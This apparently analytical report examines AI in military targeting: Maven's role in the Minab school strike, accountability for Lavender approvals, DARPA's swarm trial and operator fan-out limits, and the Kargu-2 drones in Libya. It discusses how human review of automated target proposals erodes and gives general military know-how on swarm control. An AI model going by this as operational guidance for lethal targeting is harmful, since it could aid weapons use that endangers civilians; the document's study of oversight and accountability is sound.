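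The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, somewhat below the Israeli rate in the first weeks in Gaza. The bombing did not bring a decisive victory. O'Connor reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November, and quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who says that leaders have confused speed and scale with military success.

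The best-documented failure happened on the first day, when American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while other counts reach 175. The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which were lawful targets, according to Just Security. Several accounts attribute the strike to outdated information. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. Others missed the analyst's note, and the military's computer systems did not share data properly.

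How much the software contributed is less certain. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military leaders said the site probably came from a list that Central Command had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. They said human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the internal review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven then recommended it, and that some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes.

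These accounts are compatible, because people could have put the compound on a list long ago, and Maven could have carried the mistake forward and made reviewers less likely to question it. American review seems to have had more stages than the Israeli check on junior militants, and no one has reported a 20-second limit for it. But extra reviewers add little protection if they all consult the same outdated record.

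Central Command had also lost people whose job was to look for such mistakes. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that the command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that only a handful of posts were restored during the war. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the school site before the strike. At an hour per target, ten people dividing 1,000 targets among them would need about 13 eight-hour days, while one person would need 125. Because buildings do not move, the military could have done this work before the war began.

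*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early use of Project Maven in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced. It found no evidence that the software reduced harm, although advocates of AI targeting say it makes strikes more accurate. The software may not have caused the increase, since Washington also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017.

### Who answers for an approval

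Accounts of Lavender identify no officer charged for approving one of its targets. The Israeli military says it investigates "exceptional incidents", but a strike that followed the reported rules would not have been exceptional. Abraham and Rapoport (2024) describe a nine-year Israeli surveillance operation against the International Criminal Court, which opened a full investigation in 2021. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The charges mainly concerned denying civilians food and other necessities, not targeting software.

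The inquiry into the Minab strike has also produced little public accountability. Investigators began work in March 2026 and interviewed service members involved in the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By late October the Pentagon had neither published them nor announced a date. Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. In *Iran: US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform, Accountability* (2026), Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch argues that the strike was not a "blameless mistake" because the military had plainly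 failed to take all feasible precautions.

A nominal approver can make it harder to hold senior people responsible. The approver can say the procedure required only a quick check. Those who wrote the procedure can say they chose no individual target, and can point to a directive that required independent verification. A court would then have to establish which rule officers followed, probably from records the army controls.

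But the people who set the rules may know more about the likely harm than the person who approves a strike. B. could not know which of his targets were errors. Anyone who approved general use of the lists after seeing the sample results knew that about one name in ten would be wrong. Sparrow thought it unfair to blame an officer for a machine's unpredictable choice, but here the overall error rate was predictable. The responsibility gap is therefore smaller than it appears, at least morally. Criminal guilt is harder to prove, because the law allows attacks under some uncertainty. A defender of the system could also argue that human analysts would have made as many mistakes, and nobody has published their error rate. B. said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

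Good records would help investigators trace a death to the people who set the threshold, the check and the civilian limit, but American practice shows that investigators cannot count on having such records. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Project Maven had helped to identify them. The strikes killed a student named Abdul-Rahman, and American officials acknowledged the mistake in a letter of condolence. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* reports that when journalists asked whether AI had helped to select the target that led to his death, Central Command replied that it had "no way of knowing".

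## The DARPA swarm trial of 2021: one commander and more than 100 robots

In Gaza and Iran, software reduced the work of choosing targets, but pilots and ground crews still had to carry out the strikes. A swarm, a group of uncrewed machines that coordinate with one another and take orders as a group, could reduce the number of people needed for that work too. In November 2021 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, tested swarms of more than 100 robots in a mock town. One trained person could direct about that many, counting simulated robots. But nobody in the trial had to judge whether a target was lawful, which can take a person much more time.

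### The theory of fan-out

Fan-out, the limit on how many machines one person can supervise well, depends mainly on how long each machine can manage alone. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived a simple formula for it. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working well enough after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to put it right, and most of that goes on thinking, not on pressing buttons. Each robot alternates between the two, so an operator can look after as many robots as there are interaction times in one full cycle:

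*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

Suppose a drone can search an area alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention. Its fan-out is 9/1 + 1, or ten, because the operator can deal with one drone while nine others keep searching. A higher fan-out does not always mean a better system. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into trouble, but the robot also gets less done.

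Ten drones would keep this operator busy every minute of the day. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard the operator should have seven drones. The simple formula also assumes that drones never need help at the same moment and that the operator notices every problem at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time a drone spends waiting for attention:

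*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

If each drone in the example waits two minutes on average, its fan-out falls from ten to 9/(1 + 2) + 1, or four.

To find out how long drones wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or reserve-officer trainees. Each participant used one of four versions of the control software. In the most automated version, which put the human on the loop, the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

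Drones waited mostly because the operator had not noticed that they needed anything. These lapses accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Waiting reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software, and least with the automatic version. The worst results came from a version that warned of upcoming busy periods and suggested schedule changes, because operators became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected the drones. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. The lapses resemble those of the Patriot crews, who also had to notice a rare problem in a mostly automatic system.

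Neither formula gives a fixed limit. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* showed mathematically and in simulations that the largest workable team can exceed the simple estimate, depending on the order in which the operator attends to the robots and how much the two times vary.

Both formulas also assume that each machine needs its own share of attention. If ten drones can carry out a single order together, one minute of the operator's time serves all ten. An operator with a fan-out of ten can then control ten groups, or 100 drones. DARPA's trial relied on such group orders.

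### Robots, headset and tactics

The trial was the last of six field exercises in a DARPA programme called OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET). It took place at an urban combat training site at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one of the two teams that took part, which was led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and included their own organisations. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system at the same exercise, designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

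The Raytheon team used small ground rovers and multirotor drones that anyone could buy for about $750 to $3,900 each. At those prices, the 91 robots the team prepared on one of the busiest days would have cost about $100,000 to $350,000. The drones kept flying back for people to change their batteries, which lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

The commander worked in an upstairs room with no view of the swarm and wore a virtual-reality headset. It displayed a three-dimensional model of the town, much like the sand tables on which officers plan battles. Each robot appeared as an icon with its battery level, equipment and current task. With a controller in each hand, the commander could turn the model, zoom in on a building and open a menu of orders, which the team called tactics. An operation ran roughly as follows:

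1. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in stages, and the commander released each stage by pressing a virtual button.
2. When something new came up, the commander chose a tactic and a place, such as surveillance of a particular building.
3. A program called the dispatcher picked nearby robots with suitable cameras or equipment. The commander could also name the robots individually, but this took longer.
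4. The robots planned their own routes and avoided obstacles. A drone with a low battery could swap places with a fresh one.

In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, a computer scientist at the university, compares the commander to an American football quarterback, who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

The swarm's mission was to gather intelligence, locate an important target and secure it. DARPA placed printed, machine-readable tags around the town to represent clues, bombs, hostile fighters and civilians. When a robot's camera read a tag, the software looked up the tag's number in a table and triggered the required response. Robots "neutralised" a hostile tag by coming close enough for a Bluetooth exchange, and some tags required several robots at once. A hostile tag could also disable a robot until it reached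 a "medic".

### What the two commanders managed

Two people took turns as commander. Both had worked on the project since it began in 2017, had helped develop the system, and used the headset for three to eight hours a week. Their results may therefore not apply to an ordinary soldier with a few weeks' training.

The team estimated each commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Software converted these measurements into a score from 0 to 100 every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates reached that level, or about 3.1% (Adams and colleagues report 3.2%). That is about half an hour of overload in almost 17 hours.

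The commander was overloaded in bursts. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander launched as many robots as possible at once. In the first 35 minutes, 74 real robots went out, and 16% of the workload estimates showed overload. The longest burst that day came a little later and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out which robots were still active. The next day, in strong winds, the same commander was overloaded for 4 minutes and 15 seconds while trying to give orders over a radio network that kept failing. This was the longest period of overload in the exercise.

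The figure of 100 robots includes simulated ones. The commander on 16 November deployed 103 different vehicles over a two-hour shift, but the team had only 91 real ones ready, so at least 12 must have been simulated. The team prepared 140 real robots for a shift on 18 November, but two commanders shared the work and each took half of the team's area. No one person deployed 100 real robots in any of the shifts with workload data. This matters less than it might seem, because simulated and real robots looked much the same in the headset and took the same orders. Simulated ones were easier to manage, though, since they never blocked one another's path as the real ones did.

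The workload scores also have weaknesses. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so the team could not measure visual effort, which was probably a large part of the job. Instead, it used a value from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and stress can raise a person's heart rate even when they are doing very little. The true share of overload could be higher or lower than 3.1%.

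Both commanders said that having to pick robots one by one added to their workload. One felt "red lined" when unable to trust the dispatcher to choose. In some shifts the dispatcher mixed real and simulated drones, and this commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety staff near the real ones. On another occasion the robots' reported positions were half a minute or more out of date. "We were flying blind," the commander said, but the team went on giving orders. With information that old, a person supervising an armed swarm would be of little use in stopping bad attacks.

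The commander also had help from other team members, who laid out the robots, changed batteries, watched for accidents and ran the dispatcher's computer. One of them told the commander which plans and tactics to issue. A military unit could automate some of this work, but the trial did not show that one person could use a swarm without anyone else's cooperation.

### Steering and judging

The trial tested steering capacity, the number of machines one person can send to places and assign to tasks. If a human must approve an armed swarm's attacks, the swarm also depends on judging capacity, the number of machines whose proposed targets one person can check properly.

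The coded tags removed almost all need for judgment. A civilian tag had its own number, so a robot that read it correctly could not mistake it for a fighter. No tag could represent a soldier who was about to surrender, or a civilian truck that soldiers might have borrowed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that a system that had to recognise real objects would make more false identifications. They say this could add to the commander's workload, as could displaying the software's confidence level.

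The commander would also have had little evidence for judging a real target. The programme had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, the network could carry few of them and robots often lost contact. Inside buildings there was no connection. An icon on a model of a town may be enough to decide where to send ten drones, but not whether the person in a doorway is a fighter.

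One commander can steer 100 drones, but reviewing the targets they propose can take more people. If each drone proposes a target every 20 minutes, the swarm produces five proposals a minute. At 30 seconds per review, that is enough work to occupy 2.5 people full-time. The table gives the number of reviewers needed for longer checks, and for the 70% limit on busy time that Cummings and Mitchell cite.

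| Time per review | Reviewers who never pause | Reviewers busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2.5 | 4 |
| 2 minutes | 10 | 15 |
| 10 minutes | 50 | 72 |

Group orders do not make it easier to review targets. One order can send ten drones down a street, but they may find ten different vehicles, and reviewing one tells a person little about the next. A commander could save time by approving attacks on all vehicles of a certain type before launch, but then no human would decide on each attack, and the drones would become autonomous weapons.

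Other changes could reduce the load while keeping a person in the loop. If each drone proposed a target only every 50 minutes, one reviewer working without a break could give each proposal 30 seconds. A swarm hunting warships on an open sea might well propose targets that rarely. Software could also discard weak proposals before anyone saw them. Wrongly discarding a proposal would not kill civilians, because no attack would follow. The remaining proposals would still need real checks, since Lavender's errors in Gaza were among the names that had scored above the threshold.

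### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since run more controlled tests of how people supervise several vehicles, though they have mostly measured awareness and workload. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness* (Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte, 2025), five military helicopter pilots in a simulator in Germany assigned navigation, reconnaissance and attack tasks to as many as seven drones. They were occasionally told to look at a particular drone, and cameras recorded how long their eyes took to find it.

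The median time was 0.48 seconds with two drones and 0.80 seconds with three. With more drones, the median did not rise steadily, but the times varied more. Pilots sometimes looked first at the wrong drone, often the one they had dealt with most recently. Shillig and colleagues had expected people to keep track of five to seven objects, and they concluded that capacity in this task was considerably lower. But with so few pilots, none of the differences was statistically significant. For some tasks the pilots also had to identify targets as friendly or hostile, but the researchers did not score those decisions.

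A swarm in battle also changes size as drones crash, run out of power or arrive as reinforcements. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied this with 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones, one of which vanished partway through, and had to name its colour. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made little difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, participants made more errors than when it stayed the same size, and several said they felt stressed or panicked. After a small reduction, they found the task harder than the number of drones alone would explain.

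Hunt and colleagues consider a universal fan-out limit impractical because it varies so much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour. They also accept that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and handle unfamiliar problems. Their result would still matter to an army that planned to hand one operator's drones to another during a fight, because the second operator would suddenly have more drones to supervise when mistakes could do the most harm.

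Civil studies illustrate how much the limit varies. According to Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response*, a simulation study at Adams's university found that pilots could supervise four aircraft even in complex situations, a small fraction of the number at Fort Campbell. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants either steered the swarm directly or used an interface modelled on shepherding, in which a helper robot moves the swarm. The shepherding interface lowered their average workload rating from 11.87 to 9.66 on a 21-point scale. This supports the idea behind OFFSET's tactics, that people can direct more machines when they do not have to steer each one.

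An experiment on classification came closer to measuring people's capacity to judge. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) assumes that people's accuracy depends on their workload. Participants classified moving objects on a simulated radar screen at four levels of load, from 6 tasks to 15. At each level, the researchers estimated how often people correctly picked out the objects they were looking for and how often they raised a false alarm. They used these two rates to design rules for when software should refer a decision to a person. To set a safe number of armed drones per reviewer, an army would need to measure the same rates with realistic targets and trained soldiers.

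A later American test, in January 2026, used real warheads. At Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised their attacks, and the drones then flew to three separate targets and struck them, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. A defence official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the drones were of three different types and hit their targets almost simultaneously. The test showed that one person can coordinate a lethal attack by several drones, but it required little judgment from the operator because there were only three targets, all on a military range.

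### The military case for one-to-many control

Advocates of one-to-many control argue that armies can now buy more drones than they can find people to fly. Richard Drake makes this case in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI. He cites Ukraine, where cheap drones have repeatedly disabled tanks that cost many times more, but where most drones still need their own operator. Some Ukrainian crews, however, now use swarm software. He says training one operator for a traditional remotely piloted weapon takes three to four weeks. Older and larger drones can each require as many as 150 to 200 people, including maintenance and targeting crews.

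Under one-to-many control, as Drake describes it, the operator sets objectives and limits, authorises engagements and gives the group new tasks as the battle changes. Software handles routes and coordination. He expects three benefits:

- An army could add drones without adding operators at the same rate. A thousand operators with four weeks' training each need 4,000 weeks of instruction in total, while 50 operators who supervise 20 drones each need 200. Training also recurs, because drones need new software, sensors or radios every 6 to 12 weeks to keep up with enemy countermeasures.
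- Fewer people would have to work near the front, and they would give off fewer radio signals for an enemy to find. Small control teams could spread out and move often.
- Drones could divide a job among themselves, with one finding a target, another confirming it, a third striking and a fourth jamming enemy radios. Separate pilots find this kind of coordination difficult.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex engineering and operations, describes an earlier DARPA programme called CODE, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft. Its trials included flights without communications or satellite navigation. Aircraft that can work together without a radio link are harder to stop by jamming. But if the swarm is armed, nobody can approve or halt an attack while the link is down.

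Some of the strongest claims for these systems come from companies that sell them. Auterion (2026), whose software ran the Florida test, called it a "decisive breakthrough in modern warfare". Its chief executive, Lorenz Meier, said that "the one-pilot, one-drone model is obsolete." The account of the test carried by Defense and Munitions went further, claiming that one person can now deliver the combat power of entire formations, but a test of three drones is weak evidence for that. Airbus (2026), which sells its own software for teams of drones, likewise argues that giving each aircraft its own operator demands constant, exhaustive attention. The companies' commercial interests do not make their argument wrong, and the commanders at Fort Campbell did steer far more robots than they could have driven by hand. But a manufacturer has little reason to draw attention to the reviewers an armed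 swarm might need. Drake's procurement advice, which includes contracts that reward quick integration and frequent upgrades, would also suit firms that sell control software.

An army would still need far fewer people if it reviewed every proposal carefully. In the example above, 100 drones with a pilot each need 100 pilots. One commander and enough reviewers to spend two minutes on every proposal would total 16 people. Cutting the check to 30 seconds would reduce that to five. An army short of recruits therefore gets most of the benefit from no longer piloting each drone, and comparatively little from rushing the checks. Most of the saving disappears only when checks take around ten minutes, which would require 73 people.

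Poor images and unreliable connections may be bigger obstacles to careful review than a shortage of staff. Each reviewer needs images good enough to judge a target and a connection that survives jamming, and OFFSET struggled to provide either even though no jamming was reported. Commanders who lost the link would have to call off the attacks or let the drones choose, and an opponent whose drones did not wait for approval would have an advantage while the link was down. This competition could push armies towards looser supervision even if they had enough reviewers. It also gives rivals a reason to watch each other's trials, such as a Chinese test in which one soldier supervised 200 drones.

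Replacing 100 pilots with one commander and 15 reviewers would also change whose cooperation an attack requires. Each reviewer could still refuse a target, and investigators could later question them about what they saw. If the army then removed the reviewers, it would free only 15 more people, but nobody would have looked at the individual targets. The commander could explain why the swarm went to a particular street, but not why a drone attacked one vehicle there rather than another.

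## The Kargu-2 drones in Libya in 2020: an attack whose human control is unknown

Outsiders know far less about a series of drone attacks in Libya in 2020 than about the Patriot crews, whom investigators could question, or the Israeli officers, who described their work to journalists. Some of the drones were Kargu-2s, small Turkish quadcopters that carry a warhead and dive on their target. UN investigators reported that such weapons had been programmed to attack without a link to an operator. They did not establish whether a Kargu-2 ever chose its own target, or whether one killed anybody.

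### The war for Tripoli

In April 2019 forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander who controlled eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-recognised Government of National Accord. A UN embargo had banned arms supplies to Libya since 2011, but foreign states armed both sides. The Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the embargo, called it "totally ineffective" in its 2021 report to the UN Security Council.

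At the end of 2019 Haftar had the stronger air force, and his Pantsir air-defence vehicles, supplied by the United Arab Emirates, easily shot down the government's few Turkish drones. Turkey then signed a military agreement with the government and sent frigates, anti-aircraft missiles, howitzers, rocket launchers, jamming equipment and advisers. The government's forces went on the offensive in March 2020, and Haftar's units began to retreat.

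### What the Panel wrote

Two sentences in the Panel's 548-page report started the controversy. In the first, the Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating troops and supply convoys. It gave the Kargu-2 as an example of these systems and also mentioned further loitering munitions. (STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes the Kargu-2.) In the second, the Panel wrote that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

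The word "or" leaves open which weapons made which attacks. A weapon that does not require a link may still have had one, with an operator watching. The second sentence covers a group of weapons, and the Panel's list of arms transfers to the government side includes a Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting munition. The statement about programming could therefore be true of the Harpy and false of the Kargu-2. But the Panel chose the Kargu-2 as its example, so most readers took the sentence to describe it.

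The Panel did not say where or when the Kargu-2 attacks happened, or how many there were. News reports usually date the incident to March 2020, but the Panel said only that the attacks came after the offensive began. It recorded identifying the Kargu-2 in Libya on 27 May. Its evidence is also hard to weigh, because one footnote covers the whole account of the campaign. The footnote cites confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the Panel's own analysis and social media, but does not link any of these to the claim about programming.

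The Panel did not report any deaths from the Kargu-2. Its phrase "significant casualties" referred to the Pantsir vehicles, which both ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons had attacked.

### How the story grew

The report drew wide attention in late May 2021, after articles in New Scientist and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Some outlets made clear what the report left uncertain. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the Panel did not say whether anyone had been hurt. Connecticut Public (2021) announced the "wartime debut" of autonomous weapons, but added that the Panel had not explicitly reported a death.

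Other versions added details that the Panel had not given. A Business Insider story, which drew on two tabloids and is preserved in Upstate Drone Action's *A Rogue Killer Drone 'Hunted Down' a Human Target*, replaced the convoys and retreating units with one soldier, whom one drone attacked as he tried to escape. Military Africa (2021) wrote that the drone had killed its target "without being instructed to do so". That phrase suggests that the drone disobeyed its users, whereas the Panel had described weapons doing what someone had programmed them to do.

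The line about casualties changed too. According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, Zachary Kallenborn, the drone researcher who wrote the Bulletin article, took it to mean that members of the missile crews had died. Attacks on manned vehicles may well have killed people, but this would not show which weapon killed them. Kallenborn was more careful about whether the drone had acted autonomously. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), he said it was clear that the drone could attack people autonomously, but not whether it had. The same article opens by stating as fact that the drone attacked soldiers autonomously.

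### The replies from Turkey

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone chooses whom to attack. According to EurAsian Times, he told Nikkei Asia that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel at any time before the strike. He said the drone uses autonomy only to navigate and to tell people, animals and vehicles apart.

Turkish military sources gave a similar account in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but said the drones flew themselves to the target area and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, but conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that "technologically, we can put this capability on the field."

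These people had an interest in denying the claim, and the military sources were anonymous. STM had also claimed more for the drone in its marketing than in its denial. It advertised onboard learning software that could respond to moving or stationary targets, including people. STM's current product page, *KARGU*, states that the operator carries out the whole strike, but also offers a version in which a swarm classifies objects and ranks targets. In a promotional video described by STM (2025), six Kargus find a mock vehicle and a group of personnel, and the swarm automatically splits to dive on both. An operator could have approved those dives off camera, so the video does not establish whether even the newer version can attack without human approval.

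### Why outsiders cannot tell

A drone of this kind could attack in four ways:

- **By hand:** the operator watches the drone's video and steers it into the target.
- **By lock-on:** the operator marks a target on the screen, and the drone follows it and dives, even if the radio link fails.
- **With a human on the loop:** the drone picks the target, and the operator can abort.
- **With a human out of the loop:** the operator sets an area and a type of target, and the drone attacks whatever matches.

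In the first two cases a person chooses the target, so the drone is not acting as an autonomous weapon. The Turkish accounts fit either case. The Panel's phrase "fire and forget" would also fit a lock-on attack, and only the added word "find" clearly indicates a drone searching for targets on its own. A military source could have described lock-on loosely, and the Panel could have taken the description to mean that kind of search. UNIDIR's *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, an essay from the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly argues that if the drones merely locked on to targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles.

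A soldier under attack would see the quadcopter dive in the same way however much control a human had over it. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, which makes it hard to trace a death to any one weapon. Rešlová reprints the Verge article containing his comments in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the law of war.

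The wreckage would not help much either. The warhead may destroy the drone's memory. If the memory survived, an examiner might find software that allowed the drone to attack on its own, but would still need to learn whether the operator had switched it on. The UNIDIR essay warns that examining a weapon's internals may not even reveal what it can do. Intercepted radio signals would be ambiguous, because a live video link shows that somebody could have been watching but does not show that anybody approved the attack. A dead link could mean that the drone was searching for targets on its own, or that it lost contact after an operator had marked the target.

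The best evidence would be the records of the people who launched and built the drone, if they kept them.

| Record | What it could show | Who would probably hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Control-station log | The mode, any target the operator marked, and any command to attack or abort | The unit that flew the drone |
| Saved video and link data | What the operator could see, and until when | The unit that flew the drone |
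| Mission file and software version | The search area, the target types, and whether the drone could attack without approval | The unit and STM |
| Orders, training and test reports | What commanders allowed, and what they knew about errors | The Libyan and Turkish militaries, and STM |

An investigator would have to match a log to a particular strike, perhaps through a serial number on the wreck, and check that nobody had altered the log. The operator's testimony could fill some gaps, but the investigator would first have to find out which army the operator belonged to, since it is unclear whether Turkish or Libyan soldiers flew the drones.

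The Panel had little power to obtain such material. It told the UN Security Council that Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates had either not answered its questions about arms supplies or had answered without detail. A state that will not hand over shipping papers is unlikely to hand over attack logs. (Inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would face the same problem.)

In a later case, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that Ukraine had, two years earlier, tested drones set to destroy anything in a given area, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) adds that the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers near the town of Chasiv Yar. In August 2026 the journal still treated the report as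 unconfirmed and wrote that, if confirmed, it would be the first publicly reported case of its kind. This implies that the Libyan reports had not established one.

### Who could answer for an attack

Retreating soldiers are generally lawful targets, and the Panel did not accuse anyone of using the Kargu-2 unlawfully against them. But suppose a Kargu-2 had killed a man who had dropped his rifle and raised his hands.

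The state whose forces launched the drone could be responsible for the violation whether or not an operator chose the target. A claimant would need to show what happened to the man and whose forces attacked him, but not which mode they used. Turkey's responsibility for breaking the embargo is even easier to argue, because the breach was complete once the drones reached Libya. The Panel held Turkey responsible for the transfer without having to determine how anyone used the drones.

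A criminal trial would usually need to establish whether an operator was steering the drone or it was selecting targets on its own. If an operator watched the man raise his hands and steered the drone into him, the operator would be the obvious defendant. If the drone selected him on its own, the operator may never have seen him, and the case would depend on whether the operator and the commander knew at launch that the software could not recognise a surrender, and whether they had reason to expect wounded men in the area. A prosecutor who could not establish the mode would struggle to prove either case, because the operator could blame the software and the commander could say that the operator had been in control.

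Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, considers the argument over the drone's mode irrelevant to accountability. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he argues that commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use, so artificial intelligence creates no accountability gap. He says they can meet their duties by sending such a drone only where they expect no civilians. But he accepts that the drone may fail to recognise wounded or surrendering fighters, and says that knowingly using a weapon with this defect may amount to an order to take no prisoners, which is a crime.

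Nasu is right that the commander's duty continues when the operator stops watching. A commander who had ordered that nobody should survive could be guilty whichever mode the drone was in. Without such an order, the charge Nasu describes depends on the mode, because an operator flying by hand can see a surrender and turn the drone away. Sparrow worried about killings for which nobody deserves the blame. In Libya somebody may deserve all of it, but the people who hold the evidence are the ones it might incriminate, so the victim's family would still be left without a culprit.

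### How such weapons spread

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that how quickly and widely a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both money and reorganisation, so few navies operate them effectively. Suicide bombing costs little, but some long-established armed groups avoided it because it did not fit their organisation and methods. An innovation that is cheap and requires little reorganisation should spread widely and weaken the advantage of rich states.

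The Kargu seems to belong in this last group. STM advertises that one person can operate it and prepare it in less than a minute. It weighs under eight kilograms with its warhead and has a range of about ten kilometres. A small army can add it to an infantry unit without training pilots or building an airbase.

The Libyan campaign was much more demanding. Turkish ships and guns first protected the government's forces from Haftar's aircraft. Turkish jamming neutralised his drones, Turkish advisers helped plan the operations, and artillery supported the advance. The Panel credited this combination with turning the war around, and also thought it mattered that Haftar's troops lacked the training and motivation to resist it. Libya's government could hardly have built such an organisation in a few months, but Turkey could supply one. Horowitz's second condition therefore held, although Turkey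 met it on the government's behalf.

Turkey, a middle-sized power, thus helped save an allied government and gained influence over the war. Its advantage did not last long. In May 2020 Russian fighter and attack aircraft arrived on Haftar's side, and together with Pantsirs operated by Russian contractors they created a new stand-off.

Armed drones have spread much as the theory predicts. Crisis Group (2024) reports that Turkish drones and other equipment helped Azerbaijan retake much of the territory it had lost to Armenian forces in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. In 2024, the Syrian Democratic Forces, a Kurdish-led armed group, set up a drone unit with civilian Mavic quadcopters. These examples show that smaller forces can acquire and use armed drones, but people normally fly such drones and choose their targets.

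The spread of weapons that could attack on their own is hard to measure. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, puts Kargu exports at more than ten countries. STM mentions only "various foreign military inventories". Another entry, OECD's *AI-Enabled Kamikaze Drones Showcased by Turkish Firm in Mali* (2025), describes a different Turkish company displaying attack drones at an arms fair, which is evidence of marketing but not of use. The Panel's record of a Harpy in Libya is stronger evidence, because that weapon is designed to select its own targets. The Panel named no state as responsible for the transfer.

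An embargo does little to slow this trade if suppliers ignore it. Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) reports that the Panel again found continuous breaches between October 2024 and February 2026 and named five states, including Turkey.

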